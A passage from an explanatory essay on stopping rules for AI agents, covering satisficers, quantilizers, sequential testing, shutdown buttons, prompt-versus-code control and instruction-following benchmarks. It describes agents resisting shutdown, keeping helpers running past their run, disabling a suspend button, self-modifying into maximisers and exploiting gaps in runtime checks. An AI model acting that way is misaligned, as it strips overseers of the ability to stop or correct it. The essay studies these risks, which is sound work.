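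Armstrong's own objection is that a satisficer that can modify itself may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so by that measure it does at least as well as a satisficer. A satisficer with a complicated plan may therefore find it easier to make this change and let the maximiser carry out the plan.

One commenter doubted that an agent already above its threshold would bother to rewrite itself as a maximiser, and another replied with the example of a game show. Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she is offered nine, but gets ten if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. Refusing them, as a maximiser would, raises her expected prize to exactly nine, so she has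 to become a maximiser to meet her target. A third comment pointed out that she could avoid the rewrite by choosing her whole strategy before the toss. Armstrong agreed, but concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser.

The folder agent is unlikely to rewrite itself, but other parts of that discussion apply to it. A satisficer may start helpers that keep working after it is satisfied, as the folder agent does when it launches copying jobs and then ends its run. If a satisficer must also keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on, the easiest way is to blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall without new information. A completion rule based only on the agent's own confidence has a similar flaw, since the agent can satisfy it by not looking for the invoice script.

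### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a different way to limit effort, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks from that fraction at random.

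Quantilization is useful because a quantilizer takes action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability in the original distribution (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Suppose one administrator in a thousand would keep making spare copies of a folder until the archive disk was full, and this plan scores highest because it makes losing data least likely. A maximiser would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it one time in a hundred, and would otherwise do something more ordinary. If most people in the distribution stop at a sensible point, the quantilizer usually will too, because it chooses from the actions they would take, with some selection for quality.

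The same property limits harm that the utility function leaves out. If imitating the distribution causes some expected harm, quantilizing with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times as much, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. MIRI argues that this also answers the objection about satisficers, because people would very rarely hand the task to a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

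All this depends on the distribution. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One possible reason is that an agent that quantilizes separately at each of twenty steps, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as in the original distribution, so the bound no longer sets a useful limit. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps, but only by assuming that costs are independent. According to Arbital, a quantilizer will also tend to fall short of a good outcome that is very improbable given the way things are now.

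Carey worked out that Taylor's guarantee gives the best protection when the stated goal may greatly overrate an action but can underrate it only to a limited degree. If the goal can seriously underrate good actions, either copying people or maximising the goal gives a better guarantee.

Carey then compared quantilizers with maximisers and imitators in three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its stated reward was how far to the right it was. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three tasks, but they beat imitators in only one, where a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at making a simulated figure hop forward. They did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two. One of those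 was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The experiments support imitating people's sense of when to stop more strongly than they support quantilizing it.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes more recent work that starts from the stricter premise that a general AI must not aim to maximise any function of the state or history of the world.

### Testing whether the work is done

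The calculation with the four checks used a known probability of failure. In practice, an agent has to estimate that probability from checks that are sometimes wrong, and decide after each one whether it has enough evidence.

Statisticians solved a version of the stopping problem during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by fixing the number of firings in advance, perhaps at a thousand. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see much earlier which design was better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on the problem but didn't completely solve it, then took it to Abraham Wald, who published the resulting method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

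After each observation, Wald's sequential test either accepts one of two hypotheses or continues to another observation. The choice depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the first hypothesis is true divided by their probability if the second is true. The test ends when the ratio rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The permitted error rates determine both thresholds.

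Suppose a completion check on the shared drive passes 90 per cent of the time if the task is done and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. The agent may wrongly declare the task done in 5 per cent of the cases where it isn't, and wrongly declare it unfinished in 5 per cent of the cases where it is done. Wald's formulas then give

upper threshold = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

lower threshold = 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

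Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. Two passes give 9, which is not enough. Three passes give 27, so the agent can stop and report that it is done. One failure gives 1/7, which is inconclusive, but two failures give 1/49, and the agent should carry on with the task. If the first check fails, the agent needs five passes in a row to reach the upper threshold, because failures are stronger evidence here than passes.

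If an agent began with even odds that the task was done, these ratios are also its odds afterwards. Three passes bring the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96, and two failures bring them to 1 to 49, or 0.02. An agent that began at 1 to 9, perhaps because it had only just started, would reach 3 to 1 after three passes and would need five to get past 19 to 1. Wald's error rates don't depend on the starting odds, but they measure how often the test is wrong among finished tasks and among unfinished ones, not how likely this particular task is to be finished.

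In this example the test takes about four checks on average, whether or not the task is done. Its error rates are about 3 per cent for false reports of completion and 2 per cent for false reports of unfinished work, both below 5 per cent because the ratio jumps past the thresholds instead of landing on them. QuantEcon found the same effect in a simulation with targets of 5 and 10 per cent, where the measured rates were 1.2 and 2.2 per cent. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

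Wald's test is a rule for when to stop testing. If it indicates that the task is unfinished, the agent goes back to work and changes the state of the drive. The old results no longer describe the drive, so the next round of testing has to start from scratch.

### When repeated checks are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each check gives new evidence. Among finished tasks, and separately among unfinished ones, the result of one check must not make the same result more likely on the next.

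Suppose the check is a script that compares file names but not contents. If Birch's copy has the right names but damaged files, the script will pass it every time. Three passes then provide no more evidence than one, so the odds that the task is done are 3 to 1, not 27 to 1. An agent that multiplies the odds anyway will believe it has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong when the real figure is 25 per cent. It will declare 30 per cent of unfinished tasks done, six times the error rate it was supposed to allow. Repeated failures mislead in the same way, since two of them give odds of 1 to 7, not 1 to 49.

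Partial dependence between checks also weakens the evidence from repeating them. If half of repeat checks reproduce the previous result and the other half are independent, three passes give odds of about 6 to 1, well below the threshold.

Asking a language model the same question again raises this problem. *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to repeated answers from a model to find a consistent one with fewer samples, and notes that the test's optimality assumes independent observations from the same distribution. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) develops a Bayesian rule for repeated sampling. Separate samples from one model with one prompt can be independent in the sense these methods need, and they can show which answer the model gives most often, but not whether that answer is right. If the model misreads the copying log in four samples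 out of five, more sampling will make the misreading look more certain.

Using several models may help. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), a controller chooses which model to query next and stops when one of two hypotheses reaches a set probability. Each answer adds an amount of evidence that depends only on the answer and the model that gave it, not on the controller's earlier belief. The total is accurate only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models with similar training may share many.

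*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a weaker assumption to decide how many test items are enough to measure a model's performance. It requires the results to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, and advises evaluators to randomise the order of the items. Exchangeability would not help the folder agent, because three identical results from one faulty script are also exchangeable.

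It is better for an agent to use checks that would fail for different reasons. An agent that is archiving files, for example, could compare checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents), restore a few files from the archive and open them, and look for scripts that still read the original location. Even these checks aren't fully independent, because the same agent decides what to look for.

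### When more thinking is worth its cost

Wald's test takes its error rates as given. It doesn't ask whether the decision is important enough to justify them. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), where they treated each step of computation as an action with its own costs and benefits. The net value of a computation c is

V(c) = E[utility of the action chosen after c] − E[utility of the action chosen now] − cost of c

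An agent should keep computing as long as some computation has positive net value, and act once none does. The same rule applies to gathering information. In both cases, more work is valuable only if it might change what the agent does.

In the Dogwood example, the probability that something still uses the folder is 0.3. Suppose archiving it is worth 1 if nothing uses it and −4 if something does, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Archiving now has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the agent would leave the folder alone. A search of the company's scripts finds no mention of the folder 75 per cent of the time, and the probability of use then falls to 0.16. Archiving is then worth 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20. The search is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the agent should run it if the effort of searching counts for less than that on the same scale.

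Now suppose the loss from breaking the invoice run is 10. Archiving then has an expected value of −0.76 even after a search that finds nothing, so the agent would leave Dogwood alone whatever the search found. The search is therefore worth nothing, even though the stakes are higher and the agent is just as uncertain.

That conclusion assumes only one search is available. If the agent could also search the finance department's spreadsheets, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, both searches would find nothing about 61 per cent of the time. The probability of use would then be 0.08, low enough to make archiving worthwhile, and the pair of searches would be worth about 0.09 before any deduction for running them. An agent that looks only one step ahead would miss this and stop too early. Russell and Wefald accepted looking one step ahead as an approximation because comparing every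 possible sequence of computations can take more work than the original decision.

### Termination in the options framework

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers have also made the stopping rule part of a behaviour's definition. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a behaviour, called an option, by the states in which it may begin, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state s.

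For the option "copy Birch", the termination function β could be 1 in states where the copy is complete or the archive disk is full, and 0 otherwise. When the option ends, the agent picks another, such as checking the copy or asking for more space. A termination function need not depend on the state. If β is 0.1 everywhere, an option lasts ten steps on average, whatever has happened to the files.

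Sutton, Precup and Singh allowed options to depend on their own history as well as the current state, because otherwise an option could not time out after a fixed number of steps. They also proved that if an agent interrupts an option whenever switching to another has a higher expected value than continuing, it will perform at least as well as if it had let each option run to its end. So even when the termination condition β is well chosen, an agent that can estimate those values accurately need not wait for β to end the option.

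The framework separates the rule for acting from the rule for stopping, β, while the ordinary agent loop combines both in the model's next reply. But it doesn't provide the right β for a given task. It also defines β over states, but the folder agent only has evidence about which state it is in, so in practice it would need to combine β with a test like Wald's.

### What the halting problem rules out

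No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. This result goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936).

The proof is by contradiction. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts if H predicts that it loops. When D is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about that run and no such program can exist.

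An agent that can write and run code can start any computation, so no general tool can inspect an agent's program, prompt and environment and always predict correctly whether the run will end by itself. The same limit applies to some completion checks. If the agent's task is to repair a script so that it finishes on every possible input, no single check can determine for all scripts whether the repair worked, though a programmer may still be able to prove it for a particular script.

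A runtime can still end a run without predicting what the agent would do if it continued. If the runtime starts a counter at 60, subtracts one after each tool call and exits at zero, the run can't make more than 60 calls.

The guarantee holds only if each tool call has its own time limit, because a call that never returns would keep the counter from moving. The agent must not be able to reset the counter, and any helper agents must share the same allowance, or each could begin with 60 calls of its own. Copying jobs already running in the background would need to be stopped separately.

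### Which stopping rules need a world model

A completion check needs a record of the state and some description of how observations relate to that state. In the sequential test, the figures of 90 and 30 per cent describe this relation. The test doesn't need a transition function, because it only assesses what is true now.

Deciding to abandon a task usually requires predictions. Suppose a copying job fails, and the agent thinks the fault is equally likely to be temporary, in which case each retry works half the time, or permanent, in which case no retry will work. A successful copy earns 1 point and each retry loses 0.05, so a retry is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 0.05. The first retry has a 0.25 chance. Each failed retry makes a permanent fault more likely, so the chance falls to 0.17 for the second retry, then to 0.10, 0.056 and 0.029. The agent should therefore give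 up after four failed retries.

If the agent's model contained only temporary faults, its estimated chance of succeeding on the next attempt would stay at one half after any number of failures, and it would never give up. More computation would not help, because the model doesn't include the possibility of a permanent fault. This is probably the clearest theoretical reason to consider what an agent's world model contains when deciding how it should stop. To hand a task over, the agent must also predict that someone else could find out what it doesn't know.

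An agent could learn the value of continuing directly from experience, without predicting each result. Reinforcement learning often works this way, and an agent trained on thousands of failed copies might learn to give up after four attempts without representing faults. The formulas determine which differences the agent's knowledge must be sensitive to, but not whether that knowledge should be in a table, the model's weights or a learned habit. A habit learned on one drive may be wrong on another where most faults are temporary.

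A limit of 60 calls uses none of this knowledge, so it will end a run at that point whether the run was one call from success or hopeless from the start.

### Orders to stop from outside

Under all the rules so far, an agent or its runtime stops when a condition set in advance is met. A person may also want to stop an agent that would continue under its own criterion. A good stopping criterion doesn't ensure that the agent will accept an order to stop.

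Soares considers what happens when Mickey tries to stop the broom. If the broom can predict that a shutdown would lower its expected score, it has an incentive to prevent one. The incentive may be small for an agent that has nearly finished. If it is 99 per cent confident of success now and could reach 99.9 per cent by continuing, a shutdown would lower its expected score by only 0.009. A pure maximiser would still resist if resisting lowered the score by less than that. A satisficer would have this incentive only until it reached its threshold.

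Soares sees two difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to change the score so that the agent earns its reward by being suspended once someone presses a suspend button. First, the agent might meet the letter of the definition of suspension while a helper it had started kept filling the cauldron. Second, even with a definition without loopholes, the agent might try to get the button pressed if suspension were the easier way to score, or to prevent the press if filling the cauldron were easier.

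The designers could instead adjust the score so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working. Soares explains that such an agent acts as if the probability of a press were zero. It would let someone delete the button's code as unused, or would itself build helpers that ignore the button.

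Soares wants an agent that people can switch between working and suspending, that has no incentive to influence the switch, and that avoids damaging the switch by accident. In 2017 he reported that nobody had found a way to achieve all three at once. His argument concerns systems that maximise a score and understand their own situation well enough to predict a shutdown, and it doesn't show how often a particular language model will ignore a request to stop.

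The runtime can also end the process without relying on the model to stop, as long as the agent can't alter the runtime or move its work elsewhere. For the folder agent, this depends on file permissions and control over background jobs. Ending the process during a deletion could still leave Dogwood half removed, so whoever stops the agent also needs to know what it was doing.

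## How far written instructions bind an agent

A runtime can block a deletion or end a process regardless of what the model writes. But people ask for most of what they want from an agent in words, and the model may not comply. Some engineers conclude that anything important should move from the prompt into code. Experiments partly support them, since models that follow ten rules well often fail to follow eighty. But newer models can follow much longer lists than models from a year earlier, and code can enforce only the rules that someone has managed to program.

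### The case for moving control into code

In *agents need control flow, not more prompts*, a blogger who writes as brian argues that reliable agents need their sequence of steps fixed in software. Programmers can build large systems from small functions because each function behaves predictably, which lets them reason about one part without rereading the rest. Chains of prompts lack this predictability. brian thinks anyone who has resorted to writing "MANDATORY" or "DO NOT SKIP" in a prompt has reached the limit of prompting. Fixed steps can still pass along a wrong result, so brian also wants programs that check results between steps. Without these checks, someone has to watch the run, check everything afterwards or trust the output. The essay argues from programming experience and offers no measurements.

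Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (December 2025) describes an agent that the company's security engineers developed to investigate security alerts. Their prototype was little more than a 300-word prompt that gave the model a role, data sources, steps to follow, a report format and possible verdicts. It sometimes produced excellent investigations, but at other times it jumped to a convenient conclusion. The engineers added instructions to question assumptions and check several sources, which helped somewhat, but they concluded that "prompts are just guidelines".

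They then split the investigation into separate model calls, each with one purpose and a fixed output format, and wrote an application to run them in order. Questioning the evidence, previously a line in the prompt, became a separate step. In the resulting system, a model called the Director generates questions, four expert models search different data sources, and a Critic model scores the credibility of their findings.

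The application ensures that the Critic runs, but the Critic's judgment can still be wrong. Slack's engineers warn that output in a fixed format can still contain hallucinations, and that a call can fail if the format is too complicated. After each round, the Director chooses, with advice from its prompt, whether to stay in the current phase or move to another, including the concluding one. Slack therefore moved the order of the work into code but left the halting criterion to a model. This improves on the ordinary agent loop, where a run ends whenever a reply contains no tool call, because the model now decides explicitly when to stop.

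Slack reports much more predictable behaviour but gives no before-and-after figures. The redesign also added a reviewer, many more model calls and different models for different jobs, so the fixed sequence may account for only part of the improvement. Slack's engineers later applied the same thinking to memory. According to *Prompt is not control*, an entry in the anonymous engineering wiki sysdesign-wiki, the application carries no message history between rounds and instead passes on three written records: a journal, a review of findings and a timeline.

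### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the location of control as a design choice with drawbacks either way. The title refers to Descartes's division between mind and body. Most language-model agents have a similar division between the model, which learned mainly by predicting text, and an engineered runtime that handles permissions, memory, retries and stopping. Brains lack this division, since their predictive circuits are closely connected to the ones that move muscles and process sensations. Prediction in brains evolved because it improved control.

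The paper describes three designs, which would handle the deletion of Birch differently:

| Design | Deleting Birch | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | the model reports that the copy looks complete, and an administrator deletes the original | people keep the authority to act | the administrator may come to approve bad advice out of habit |
| Cartesian agent | the model requests the deletion, and the runtime allows it if the files match | developers can log, test and restrict each request | behaviour may depend on small details of the interface |
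| Integrated agent | the model has learned from experience when a deletion is safe | the agent may adapt better to disturbances | people have fewer places to inspect or stop it |

Most current agents are of the Cartesian type, and their main structural drawback is what the paper calls the symbol bottleneck. Information in the runtime must reach the language model as text, and the model's decisions must go back as text or a tool call. If the runtime has a record that Birch's copying job is still running but never puts it in the context, the model can't use it. In the other direction, a delete command normally has no field for "I am only fairly sure that nothing uses this". A developer can add one, but must first realise that it matters. An explicit world model kept by the runtime has the same limitation, because the language model can use only the parts that reach its context.

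Changes to a prompt template or a tool description can alter an agent's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. A model may then seem less capable than it is until a small fix to the interface sharply improves its performance. This makes agents harder to evaluate before release. A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers, since it does not always reflect the computation that produced the model's action.

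*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will move into the model. When developers train agents on the results of their tool use, the agents learn which tool to choose, how to recover from errors and when to stop, even if the runtime around them remains. This may make them more coherent over long tasks, but it also leaves people with less ability to control them from outside. An agent trained hard on outcomes may also learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. These are predictions from a conceptual paper that reports no experiments of its own.

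### Following many instructions at once

The clearest evidence about the limits of prompts comes from tests that keep adding instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced one called IFScale, in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. The best of 20 models from seven providers included only 68 per cent of the words when the list had 500.

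*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, describes how models declined in different ways as the number of instructions grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

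In May 2026 Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, ran the test again. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* first reproduced the earlier results on three of the original models, to within about 10 percentage points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words:

| Model | What happened as the list grew |
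|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | missed about half of 5,000; a safety filter also blocked many requests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | did very well up to 5,000, then often spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | included 99 per cent up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, then sometimes broke off with an apology |

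This is strong evidence that advice about prompts goes out of date quickly. A developer who kept prompts under 200 instructions because of the 2025 results would be working around a limit that these models no longer have, at least for this kind of instruction. Arize acknowledges that including a word is only a proxy for following other rules. Some of the samples were also small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that follows 99 per cent of 5,000 instructions still breaks 50. Fifty missing words hardly matter in a business report, but an agent that breaks 50 instructions could skip the one to verify a copy before deleting the original.

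Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, used this stricter standard and counted an answer as a success only if it followed every rule. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always present: a word-count range, a first word, a closing sentence, a number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words, and a program checked them all. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules. The table gives the percentage of essays without a single violation:

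| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote a perfect essay.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Arize's comes from the scoring. If a model follows each rule 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all of 80 rules in only about 2 per cent of its essays. The same model would score 95 per cent on IFScale. The right measure for an agent depends on the rules, because missing one formatting preference out of 80 is a minor fault, while breaking one safety rule out of 80 may destroy a folder.

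Independent mistakes don't fully explain the collapse, however. Eliav found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five rules that were always present. With ten rules in total, Sonnet 5 followed all ten, including those five, in 94 per cent of essays, so the added rules must have made the original five harder to follow. One plausible reason is that an essay is harder to keep within its word limit when it must include dozens of particular words. A developer who adds a rule to the prompt after every mishap may likewise weaken the rules already there.

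Some instructions are also much harder to follow than others, even when given alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o always followed a ban on commas but wrote the requested number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time. Kutomanov reports that, in the same work, a program found that 21 per cent of answers to prompts with ten instructions followed all ten, while a language model acting as judge put the figure at 66 per cent. A model that checks an agent's compliance can therefore greatly overestimate it, which matters for any system that uses a second model to decide whether a run may end.

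Kutomanov's own experiment removes these differences in difficulty. GPT-4o mini received lists of rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text, and a program checked about 640,000 replacements. The model made 95 per cent of them correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only up to 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. So accuracy depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the figures are weak evidence about newer ones.

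### Policies, long conversations and repeated runs

An agent's instructions usually contain conditions, exceptions and descriptions of tools, and they have to hold throughout a long task. Kutomanov summarises several tests that come closer to such instructions than a list of words does. AgentIF uses prompts from actual agent applications, and the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of them. Models had the most trouble with complicated conditions and tool descriptions. AdvancedIF uses 1,645 dialogues written by experts, some of which test whether a model keeps to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies before the user writes anything. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode met every criterion in 77.9 per cent of dialogues, averaged over the test's three types of dialogue. A judge model scored the responses, so that figure may be somewhat too high.

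A company that runs the same agent every day also needs to know whether it will follow a policy every time, and an average from single runs doesn't show this. If GPT-5 had a 78 per cent chance of passing each dialogue, it would pass the same dialogue eight times in a row only about 14 per cent of the time. If it always passed some dialogues and always failed the rest, it would pass 78 per cent of them all eight times. The second pattern would be much easier to manage, because testing would reveal which cases fail and a developer could block them in code.

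Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation continues. In SEQUOR, a test with dialogues of 50 turns, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11 per cent with a single constraint and by more than 38 per cent with several at once. The constraints came from real conversations and covered matters such as style, language and format.

Repeating instructions improves compliance. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which users added requirements over as many as 20 turns, restating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. In Mittal (2026), models' compliance with requirements on the form of their answer fell by 2 to 21 per cent when they also had to do a second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. A reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent in many cases. These results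 suggest a compromise between prompting and enforcement, in which the runtime decides when to show the model a rule again. For example, it could repeat the rule about verified copies each time the folder agent is about to choose a tool. The agent could still ignore the rule, but it would be less likely to lose track of it.

Mittal also found that the extra task barely reduced compliance with prohibitions but cut compliance with requirements for the end of an answer by up to 50 per cent, the largest drop. If the same holds for actions, the folder agent would be more likely to omit its final check than to break a ban on deleting files. But these rules were about the form of a text, so the result may not carry over to agents with tools.

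### Wording, format and placement

Earlier models did not follow written instructions the way a computer runs code, since rephrasing an instruction could change the results even when its meaning stayed the same. Eliav cites a 2024 study by Sclar et al. in which changing only spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. A 2024 study by He et al. compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and the more capable models were less sensitive to the choice.

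Rewording instructions still affects later models. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presents each task in several close variants, some paraphrased and some with a distracting addition. A model gets credit only if it succeeds on all of them. Scores were up to 61.8 per cent lower than on the usual test, and GPT-5, the most robust model, scored 18.3 per cent lower. The stricter scoring would lower results somewhat even if wording had no effect, because a model that fails at random has more chances to fail.

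Eliav found that format had little effect on rule-following in most of the newer models. Switching between plain text, Markdown, prose and a table usually changed compliance by less than 3 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception that a developer would not have expected from testing the other four models. With 40 rules, it followed them 18 points less often in prose than in plain text, and many of the affected answers contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model's private checking of the rules.

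Format matters more when a model has to look up facts in a very long context, as it might with an explicit world model. Eliav generated a fictional encyclopaedia of 8,780 entries and asked models about individual facts in it. All formats worked almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38 per cent of questions correctly from plain text and at least 82 per cent from every other format. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, answering 87 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent from Markdown. The folder table is far too short for its format to matter in this way, but a record of every file on a company's drives might be long enough.

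The placement of the rules had no consistent effect on compliance. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. The move made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

Eliav left the system prompt empty when the rules were in the user's message, so the two never conflicted. In practice they can. The developer's standing instructions might require a verified copy before every deletion, while a user in a hurry tells the folder agent to skip the check. The model then has to choose between them, and the placement results give no reason to expect that it will always favour the developer. A runtime that blocks the deletion of unverified folders will do so whichever instruction the model follows. It will also block deletions when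 the user is right to skip the check, for instance because the checking program has broken and someone has already compared the files by hand.

### What enforced rules leave out

Enforcement works best when someone can write the rule down completely. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, report that 78 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves rather than bad strategy. People usually solve this by writing a program that checks each move. Lou and colleagues had the model write the program itself, which shows that moving a rule into code need not take much human work, and that a model can state a rule precisely and still fail to follow it in play.

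A shared drive has no complete set of rules like those of chess, where the legality of a move depends only on the game so far. "Do not delete a folder unless its copy matches" is easy to turn into code because a program can compare the files. It is harder to code "Do not delete a folder that is in use" because nobody has defined "in use". A developer might substitute "edited in the past year". That rule protects the Cedar folder but lets the agent delete the Dogwood folder, because the invoice script reads Dogwood's price list without changing its date.

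Suppose 40 folders on a larger drive are still in use. A model instructed to spare them overlooks one in 20, so it deletes two on average. The coded rule about dates protects 30 of them and misses the same ten every time. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the 40 folders, using both safeguards reduces the expected loss to half a folder. If the model also relies mainly on dates, its mistakes will tend to fall among the ten folders that the rule misses, and the rule may add almost no protection.

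Prompts can also lead to useful actions that no one planned. In one Slack investigation, the commands behind the original alert turned out to be harmless. While reviewing the experts' work, the Critic found an exposed credential in a related process, which an expert had wrongly assessed as secure. The Director then redirected the investigation towards it. A program that only followed up the original alert would have closed the case. The result depended on both the application, which ensured that a review took place, and a general instruction, which left the Critic free to notice something unexpected.

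sysdesign-wiki draws the line in a similar place. It recommends prompts for an agent's role, background knowledge, examples and guidance within a single task, and code for the order of steps, permissions and anything that must always hold. It also notes that more capable models can follow longer procedures reliably, so a task that needs a fixed sequence today may not need one later, and that a team which moves control into code has to maintain that code. A fixed sequence written for an older model could eventually hold back a newer one.

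But neither better instruction-following nor stricter enforcement would show the folder agent that Dogwood is in use. The runtime can block the deletion only if a record marks the folder as needed, and the model can obey the instruction only if it has, or looks up, information about what still reads the price list.

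## Tests of the world models that trained systems hold implicitly

Experiments can partly show how much a trained network has learned about its surroundings, and researchers use three kinds. They read the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and alter them to see whether its behaviour changes. They check whether all its outputs are consistent with one coherent world. They give it planning problems that require it to predict the result of each action. The results suggest that training often produces some kind of internal model, though it may contain little beyond what the training task required.

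### Reading and altering activations

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, with an arbitrary token for each square and no description of the rules or the board.

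After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some fact about the world from a network's activations. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent when it was applied to an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent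 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a linear representation in the same network by using probes that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. Without using labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

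A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The folder agent's context might contain the size of Birch's incomplete copy, where any reader could find it, yet the agent might delete the original without taking that size into account. A complex probe can also do some of the computation itself. If several descriptions of the world are readable from the same activations, a probe can't show which one affects the output.

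Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. If the network was using the board representation, its predictions should now fit the altered board, and they did. Over 1,000 positions, its predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, whereas the unaltered predictions would have contained 2.68. The method worked equally well on 1,000 positions that legal play could never produce, so the network couldn't have been trained on them.

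### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

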